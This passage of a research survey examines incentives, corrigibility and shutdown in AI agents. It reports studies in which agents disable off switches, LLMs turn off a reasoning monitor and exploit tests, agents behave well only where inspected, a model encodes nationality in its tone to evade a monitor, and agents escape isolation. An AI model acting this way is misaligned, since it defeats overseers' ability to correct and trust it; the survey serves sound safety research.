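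*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims directly at getting agents to accept corrections. The agent can freely reject any update. For each action, it immediately receives the reward it would expect under its original goal if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. In the diamond example with a bonus of 0.1, collecting diamonds and accepting the update scores 10.1, collecting them and rejecting it scores 10, and blocking the update scores at most 9.1, so the agent accepts. Like a TI-ignoring agent, it plans as if its goal won't change, but here the goal really can stay the same, so developers can train the reward prediction on cases where updates don't go through. If blocking the update didn't lower its score, though, the agent would have no reason not to block it.

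In one gridworld, two kinds of tile on the way to a target could send a shutdown signal, but the designers had approved only one kind as a channel. The agent could press a button to disable either. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually disabled only the unapproved channel and accepted a shutdown request from the approved one. Agents trained in standard ways almost never did this. Hudson also tested three large language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they were also told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, although they still exploited the tests in 92% of cases. This shows that the models can follow such a goal when a prompt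 describes it, but Hudson leaves training a language model on one to future work.

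## Checking whether a trained policy has the incentives in the diagram

The graphical tests describe the best policy for the objective in the analyst's diagram. Training adjusts a policy gradually through trials, so the result depends on the update rule, what the agent happened to try, and what it could learn from its data. A trained robot may therefore leave its off switch alone when the diagram predicts that the robot will disable it, or disable the switch when the diagram predicts that it won't.

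### The learning algorithm determines the diagram

Overseers sometimes correct an agent by replacing its action, as when a safety driver brakes for a self-driving car. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this by adding a rule to a Markov decision process. The rule, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers an overseer who inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

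An agent can avoid such overrides by moving to states where they constrain it less, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive instead adjusts its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by looking harmless to an inspector.

Whether an agent learns to do either depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. In the switch example, suppose pressing the switch replaces the action "work", which earns 10, with "stop", which earns 0. The robot has to estimate the value of starting work with the switch intact.

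- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the overseer would allow it. This is 10, and disabling the switch earns 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone.
- SARSA uses the value of a next action drawn from the policy. In the "virtual" version, this is the action the robot would choose, so the estimate is again 10. In the "empirical" version, it is the action that actually happened, so the estimate is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the robot disables the switch.
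- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour the ones that earn the most. Disabling the switch earns 9 and leaving it alone earns 8, so the robot disables it.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The diagram for these algorithms has no arrow from the override rule to the action, so it admits neither adversarial incentive. Empirical SARSA accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action, so it has only the state incentive. In some problems, it has no solution to converge to. Evolution strategies have both incentives.

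One of their experiments separates these cases. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the table follow from the payoffs.

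| Algorithm | Preferred setting | Action in simulation | Action chosen in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | reality | exploit | exploit (supervisor aborts) | −2.6 |
| empirical SARSA | simulation | exploit | exploit (supervisor aborts) | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | reality | complete the task | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always completed the task honestly in reality would earn an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these agents exploit the flaw openly, which reveals it to the supervisor.

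In a gridworld with an off switch, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone, while agents trained with the other two methods disabled it. In another gridworld, the agent could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. The Q-learning and virtual SARSA agents drank it and the others avoided it, because an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself.

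Designers can get both cases right by choosing what the training data record. If the data record the action the drunken agent intended, Q-learning treats its stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Recording the intended action can go wrong with an off switch, though. If the data show that the robot chose to work and then lost power, Q-learning will estimate that working earns 8 and will disable the switch.

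The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and the experiments used very small worlds. Developers often train language models with policy gradients, a method Langlois and Everitt didn't test.

### Does the policy pursue the reward?

Even if the analyst has drawn the right diagram, the policy may pursue something other than reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward above all else, because reward is a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. He imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. Thinking about the button has never led to a press, so training has not strengthened any tendency to seize the button.

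The usual argument for expecting agents to seek reward relies on convergence theorems like those of Langlois and Everitt. Turner replies that these theorems assume an agent that tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that get reward, because it selects equally for agents that get anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. In a new setting, the agent that seeks red objects may competently pursue the wrong thing, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

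The robot with an editable reward file earns 8 on average by working and 79 by editing the file, so an optimal agent would edit it. But if write protection prevented the robot from ever editing the file in training, Turner's argument suggests that it would keep working even if the protection later failed.

But suppose the file is open during training, and the robot tries editing it at random on one day in 10,000. Over 1,000 days, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10%. If it does, and the overseer doesn't press the switch, it earns nearly ten times its usual reward. By Turner's own account, that reward strengthens the behaviour. An incentive therefore still predicts which behaviour training will strengthen once the agent tries it, whatever the agent's goals. Turner accepts that asking which policies training selects is useful, mainly for finding possible failures whose mechanism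 one can then examine. He also recommends keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict how pressing it would affect the agent itself.

Turner's argument is strongest for an agent that learns directly which actions to take, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to such methods. It is harder to apply to an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Language models are also a harder case, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may think about it from the start. Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed them.

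### What a capable agent must know about causes

A robot that doesn't know that pressing its off switch will stop it has no reason to disable the switch. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that sufficiently adaptable agents can't stay ignorant of such things. Their theorem concerns an agent with one decision and one utility, and changes to its environment called local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or transform its value without reference to any other variable. They make four main assumptions.

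- The agent is told what has changed and has to choose well at once, without further training.
- It can do this for every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and for every random mixture of them.
- Its decision doesn't affect its utility by way of the environment.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

For almost all such problems, the agent's optimal policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of all the variables that affect the utility, along with its probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

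The third assumption excludes the switch example, where the robot's choice affects its reward by affecting whether it is running. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the result holds without this assumption.

We can adapt their method to find out how often the overseer presses, using only the robot's choices. We tell the robot that, with probability 1 − q, someone will prevent the overseer from pressing today, and that otherwise everything is normal. If the overseer normally presses with probability p, the chance of a press is qp. The robot disables the switch when 10(1 − qp) is less than 9, that is, when qp is more than 0.1. If its choice changes at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.2. Repeating this with and without a visitor in the building would show whether visitors affect how often the overseer presses.

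*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an earlier and shorter account, requires the agent to be exactly optimal and the analyst to know the utility function and the part of the graph immediately around the decision. An analyst who is wrong about the robot's reward would therefore draw the wrong conclusions about what the robot knows.

These theorems also imply that an agent can't adapt to every change if its training data don't settle the direction of a causal arrow. In the earlier example, a lamp lights when, and only when, the overseer gives the shutdown instruction, so a robot that stops at the right times could be responding to either. To respond correctly when someone switches on the lamp by hand, the robot would have to know whether the instruction causes the lamp to light or the reverse. Its good record in training doesn't show that it knows this. *The Impossibility of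 Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an agent robustly capable only if it acts optimally after every such change. For example, if someone tampers with a wind sensor, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the sensor's reading and uses other evidence.

*General agents contain world models* proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent can handle any goal made up of at most n subgoals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices, we can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

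√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.2 and the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best agent, the error is at most 0.2 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and about 0.06 for goals with up to 101. An agent competent at long tasks must therefore know a one-in-five risk quite accurately, while one competent only at short tasks might have little idea of it. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were good even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

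However, we can't infer these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. An agent also needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to adapt to many environments. Pursuing many goals doesn't require knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so an agent could be very good at its tasks and still be wrong about the lamp.

Real agents adapt to only some changes, so the theorems don't show how much any particular agent knows. The theorems show that a policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

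### MONA: removing an incentive during training

*MONA* tests whether cutting a path in the diagram changes what a trained system does. Its method replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval of each action. Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

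In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes half of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and trivial tests earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, writing either kind earns 0.9, so training favours neither.

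Over ten runs of each method, the models trained in the ordinary way learned to write overly simple tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned less reward and wrote better programs.

In the second task, the model assessed loan applications by rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, a decision based on cash flow was right 70% of the time and one based on nationality was always right. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

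The researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The performance of the ordinary models fell sharply, while that of the MONA models stayed about the same. An ordinary model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary.

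In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in its wording, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. An incentive analysis alone would have predicted that the model would mention it openly.

In the third task, a gridworld agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. MONA agents didn't do this, and when the researchers made the approval less accurate, letting the agent look a few steps ahead could still produce good behaviour.

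The source of the approval was crucial. In the loan task, the researchers tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the copy's result as the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality. In the diagram, this change restored a path from the summary, through a later decision, to the reward.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the expected test answers. A model may also have goals from other parts of its training that lead it to hack over several steps even without an incentive to. And the method gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, like AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. The team didn't recommend using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

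### Reward hacking in deployed models

Larger models show the same general pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks that involve using tools. It compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to measure the effect of reinforcement learning after the initial training. On identical tasks, R1-Zero, which had this extra training, hacked substantially more often. The paper also cites 2025 reports of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and of similar behaviour by o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 in a chess environment.

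Comparisons like this can't fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other differences between the models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoids part of the problem by starting with models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with checkable answers became a standard part of training. So any hacking its models learned would have come from the experiment.

This evidence supports the prediction that training strengthens hacks that earn reward. It doesn't settle Turner's question, because when a model hard-codes test answers, its goal could be reward or just passing the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also cites a 2025 finding that models trained on minor hacks went on to hack in new ways and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways. A diagram of the training task would not predict the unrelated behaviour, which may earn no reward in that task.

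### A checklist for the analyst

1. Draw the quantity that each training update uses. If the developers also compare copies of the agent and keep the best ones, draw the score they compare.
2. Find out whether the training data record the action the agent chose or the one that happened after an overseer stepped in.
3. Trace everything that the overseer's approval depends on. If real or simulated outcomes feed into it, add those paths.
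4. Search the training runs for the behaviour that the graph admits. If the agent never tried it, its absence is weak evidence about what more training would produce.
5. Score the agent on a measure that training doesn't use, and investigate if its training reward rises while this score falls.
6. Change one input at a time, such as the instruction or the lamp, and see whether the agent's choice changes.
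7. Describe altered circumstances to the agent and find the point at which its choice changes. The robot in the switch example should change its choice when the chance of a press passes 0.1. If it changes elsewhere, either it has the wrong model of its overseer or its goal isn't the reward in the diagram.
8. Offer the agent choices between doing the task and getting the reward, in a setting where it can do no harm.

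## Measuring intention and goal-directedness in language-model agents

The tests so far require the analyst to know the agent's reward. Nobody can write down the objective of a language model that has learned from internet text, human ratings and reinforcement learning, and receives a new goal in each prompt. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from how it reacts to changed circumstances.

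### What it is to intend an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

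In a SCIM, we compare the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}]

The right side of the inequality is what the alternative would earn if the variables Y took the values they have under π in a set of situations W. The agent intends those values of Y in those situations if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller Y or W.

In the switch example, the robot earns 9 by disabling its switch and would earn 8 by leaving it alone. If it were guaranteed to keep running whenever the overseer pressed the switch, it would earn 10 by leaving the switch alone. The robot therefore intends, by disabling the switch, to keep running on days when the overseer presses it. This intention doesn't extend to other days, when the robot would run anyway.

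Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, but they can differ in a particular model. When disabling the switch lowers the robot's utility by 3, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown but doesn't intend to be shut down. It leaves the switch on to avoid that loss, and shutdown is a side effect. If it disabled the switch and still shut down on the same days, its utility would be 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 8.

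Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave an earlier causal definition of intention in 2018, under which an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues consider a recommender that holds users' attention with addictive videos and earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, which it can't influence. Under the newer definition, it intends the watching that its videos cause. The newer definition also accounts for the agent's beliefs, so a man who plans to kill his uncle but accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle didn't intend that death.

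### An agent that delays its shutdown

To test whether a system with an unknown objective intends an outcome, we guarantee that outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as the definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

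Suppose three robots receive a shutdown request. Each can stop at once or first run a backup, which takes ten minutes and lowers its reward by 1. All three run the backup, for different reasons.

| What the robot values | Nothing guaranteed | Files already saved | Ten more minutes guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved files (worth 5) | runs backup | skips it | runs backup | skips it |
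| ten more minutes of running (worth 5) | runs backup | runs backup | skips it | skips it |
| both (worth 4 each) | runs backup | runs backup | runs backup | skips it |

The robot that values saved files delays its shutdown only as a side effect of the backup. The robot that values running time runs the backup to delay its shutdown. The robot that values both would appear to intend neither if we guaranteed one outcome at a time. It would still run the backup to get the other outcome, which is worth 4, because running the backup loses it only 1. The definition therefore covers sets of outcomes, but ten possible outcomes make 1,023 sets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

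### What the test found in trained systems

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places collected the coin and no longer headed for the end, so it intended to get the coin.

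Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

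Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. The added sentence was meant to guarantee that the user had this knowledge, but naming the explosive probably also made the model recognise what it was translating, or gave more weight to its training to avoid harm.

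These were demonstrations with individual conversations, and the researchers themselves judged whether an answer had meaningfully changed. They also had to assume that GPT-4 adapts to new circumstances roughly as an optimal agent would.

### Deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward, Everitt, Belardinelli and Toni, defines deception in terms of intention. As Sahbane and colleagues summarise it, an agent deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold.

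- The agent intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The agent doesn't believe the claim.

The target counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

In Sahbane and colleagues' game, a weak agent defends to avoid an attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3 points on average, more than the 2.9 for always defending, so the agent intends to prevent the attack. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the agent was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the agent was weak. Because the agent also knows that it is weak, it is deceiving its opponent.

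Under this definition, a robot can deceive its owner without making any statement, in a case that shutdown instructability permits. When a faulty day costs the owner 30, the robot can cover its warning light and the owner will still let it work. The robot intends the owner's decision, because it would do just as well with the light uncovered if the owner were certain to let it work. On a faulty day, the owner acts as though there were no fault, but would stop the robot if they saw one.

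The definition of belief is unusual because an owner who knows that a fault occurs one day in five, and accepts the risk, still counts as believing that there is no fault today. The definition makes belief testable from behaviour, but it also counts some informed gambles as false beliefs.

### A score for goal-directedness

The test for intention gives a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, considers agents of every level of competence. An agent with competence β chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). For one decision with n options, the score is

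max_β E[log π_β(D)] − log(1/n)

which is the accuracy of the best such prediction minus the accuracy of a random guess.

If the robot in the switch example disables its switch 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 4, about 1.39. The average log probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its score is 0.19. A robot that always disables the switch scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. Multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change these scores.

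A robot that always leaves the switch alone also scores 0.69, because consistently doing the worse thing is as predictable as consistently doing the better one. The robot with the fixed rule "always disable" gets the same score, though the procedure in *Discovering Agents* would not label it an agent. The score measures behaviour in one environment and doesn't measure how the agent would respond if that environment changed.

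When the utility function is unknown, researchers can choose some variables and search for the function of them that best predicts the behaviour. With this method, they can mistake a means for an end. If disabling the switch carried no penalty, the robot's state would block every path in the diagram from its choice to its reward. A theorem in the paper then implies that the robot would score at least as high for pursuing some goal about whether it is running as for pursuing reward.

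The measure is hard to use on language models. Researchers need to run many policies in the same environment, and any model that always gives the same answer to a prompt would get the maximum score for the goal of producing its own text.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability. They ask how much of its ability a model uses on the goal it is given:

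goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a random choice of blocks gives a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and it builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a simulated world with three to five blocks. The models had to build the tallest two-block tower from noisy height measurements, plan two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random errors and distractions, and complete a task combining all three. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested it on the separate steps, then simulated what it would achieve on the larger task if it did each step as well there.

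Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

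Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. In a later experiment with 240 runs, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* found that motivational wording had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated resources such as model size and thinking time raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

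The block tests date from March and April 2025 and excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Later, *Just Do It!?* (2025) found the opposite fault in agents that operate a computer, which pursued goals without enough regard for feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at 63.3% and 65.5%. These rates can't show whether newer models make fuller use of their abilities, because an agent can put much or little effort into a bad plan.

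### Giving an agent its own diagram

Diagrams can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, the agent labels each utility node in its own CID as either helpfulness or safety, and the researchers add the diagram to the prompt as text. They compare this with existing safety prompts on three benchmarks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Test | Existing safety prompt | Causal Influence Prompting |
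|---|---|---|
| refuses risky tasks on a phone | about 26% | 80% |
| refuses to run harmful code | 31% | 47% |
| refuses openly harmful requests | about 74% | 87% |
| resists instructions hidden in messages or posts | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. In the paper's results, the performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by up to 14% on harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages, although the paper's summary reports no noticeable over-refusal on the phone tasks.

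Revising the diagram mattered most when danger appeared partway through a task. Without revisions, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 80% to 37% on the phone tasks but hardly changed on the code tasks, where the harmful code was visible from the start. The researchers didn't test a version with revisions but no arrows, so the gain may come more from checking for risks at every step than from causal reasoning. Hidden instructions led two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

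### Training an agent to report what it knows

A diagram that a model writes shows its beliefs only if the model reports them honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses CIDs to show why training on feedback can't guarantee honesty. In the paper, an answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. If an agent knows enough about its environment, its honest answers are also the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers seems a good way to train for honesty.

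Suppose trainers ask a robot whether it has a fault and check its answer against a warning light, which is always right during training. One robot learns to report faults, and another learns to report whatever the light shows. Both earn full reward. If the light later fails to show a fault, only the first robot answers honestly.

The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. A training method that doesn't favour any particular agent among those that perform optimally in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the method is certain to produce such an agent, because an agent has to reproduce those mistakes to get the most reward.

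The proof assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables and understand questions in the same way, that the questions are only about the values of variables, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to help them. The most important assumption is that training favours neither honest nor dishonest agents. Real training might favour honest reporting, perhaps because it is simpler to learn, or developers might use evidence from the model's internals. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest agent.

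### Does the prompt supply the motive?

In the heart-attack test, the prompt told GPT-4 that an ambulance was coming. A critic could object that the prompt supplied the causal graph, so the new answer showed only that GPT-4 understood the story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar problem, because language models readily play roles and it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception.

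In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested the objection on two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and was then asked whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it answered.

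| Change to the prompt | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| the manager doesn't already know about the tip | +33 points | +13 points |
| the same change, with a positively worded question | +59 points | +25 points |
| the same change, with a negatively worded question | +8 points | +1 point |
| the prompt spells out the tactic of concealment, as well as a goal and a reason to conceal | +48 points | +24 points |

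Changing what the manager knows is a version of the test for intention. The models were less inclined to lie when the manager already knew about the tip and so couldn't be misled, which suggests that they favoured the lie partly for its effect on her. But a model that was only continuing a story could also predict that a character wouldn't bother to lie to someone who knew the truth. The large effects of wording and of spelling out the tactic support the critic.

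Telling the models that their objective was to maximise returns also made them more likely to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. The effect was smaller in that case, and checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below standard, so this is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

Shkolnikov also shows that single answers and later explanations are unreliable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Where the settings allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, often even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. When he told models to secretly choose one of ten options and later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because they had never made a choice. A model's account of why it delayed a shutdown could be invented in the same way.

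The objection is therefore strong against claims that a model developed its own motive, but weaker against the claim that it is pursuing a goal, because Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on where a goal came from. Pursuing a goal set by a prompt can also cause harm. Shkolnikov describes models in a cybersecurity test that escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside systems while pursuing the task in their prompt.

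Testers can reduce the problem by changing the agent's surroundings instead of its prompt, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. For the robot that delays its shutdown, testers could save the files and let the robot discover this. They could also add irrelevant details that resemble goals, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that such details affected the agent it tested. If the robot stops delaying when told in a prompt that the files are safe, but not when it discovers this itself, the test has measured how it responds to prompts.

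## What this research has given to work on corrigibility, and where it stopped

Carey and Everitt published their conditions for safe shutdown in 2023. In his thesis the following June, Carey wrote that their impact was "not yet demonstrated", but that the definition could become a standard for judging proposals to control AI. In 2025 and 2026, one proposal for corrigible agents based a proof on the definition, two others cited it but took a different approach, and two studies of shutdown did not use it.

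### A proof that builds on the definition

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from January 2026, uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to prove that its agent benefits the human. It then extends the result to agents that have learned their goals imperfectly. Suppose the agent fails with probability p, for example by lying or acting without approval. If the human expects a utility of g when the agent doesn't fail and can lose at most B when it does, their expected utility is at least (1 − p)g − pB. This is zero or more if p is at most g / (B + g). The owner of the faulty robot gains 8 a day and can lose 50, so the limit on p is about 14%. If the worst loss were 10,000, the limit would be 0.08%.

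The bound allows for the agent's mistakes but not the human's, since the proof assumes perfect vigilance. The paper also criticises earlier work on CIDs for assuming an explicit account of the human's utility, which makes that work harder to use in practice. The paper's agent can defer to the human without such an account, but the proof that this is beneficial has the same weakness, because vigilance depends on the human's utility.

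### Other routes to an agent that accepts shutdown

Hudson's October 2025 paper lists the three conditions as further things to want from a corrigible agent. The method makes the agent obedient, but its vigilance and caution depend on the goal that the designers start with. If they want the robot to repair its warning light, they have to reward it for doing so.

Hudson also defines corrigibility differently, calling a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update. The robot that persuades its overseer fails this test, because it would have no reason to persuade anyone if a shutdown instruction couldn't affect it. The test closely resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, which also guarantees an outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. But Hudson's test doesn't need a diagram, so designers can apply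 it to a reward function without first working out how every variable affects every other.

Conitzer (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. If people are to decide when an AI system stops, they have to judge it well and then act on that judgement. He doubts we can count on either, because a system may be hard to assess and people may want to keep benefiting from it.

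Conitzer suggests giving the AI system the main goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as a secondary goal. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with its off switch between them. Designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak, so that any dangerous capability would let the system escape it. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down when it visits. A system that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its main goal at once, and would have no reason to do anything else with that access.

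This deliberately creates the incentive that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it still relies on human judgement. Conitzer's informal proof assumes that designers have anticipated every dangerous capability, that capabilities don't jump past the warning level between one system and the next, that the system presses the switch, and that people then stop building stronger systems. If people instead strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown and try again, the safeguard fails.

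Another approach changes how the agent compares possible futures. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that a condition called Neutrality+ can keep agents both useful and easy to shut down. As Thorstad explains the underlying idea, the agent has preferences only between futures of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to run for longer. In gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), agents trained this way chose almost at random between short and long games and played each one nearly as well as possible.

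Thorstad objects that such an agent can give up a lot of useful work. If it could collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one, it would choose each game half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown might think this worthwhile, but indifference to how long it runs doesn't ensure that the agent keeps its overseer informed.

### Shutdown research without causal diagrams

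Thorstad's June 2026 paper reviews the formal arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown. It discusses Thornley's work and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar, but none of the work on causal influence diagrams.

Under Thornley's 2024 theorem, an agent reliably prevents its off switch from being pressed if staying on would better satisfy its preferences and it cares only about the results of tampering with the switch, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that an agent might care about disobeying a request it has heard. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

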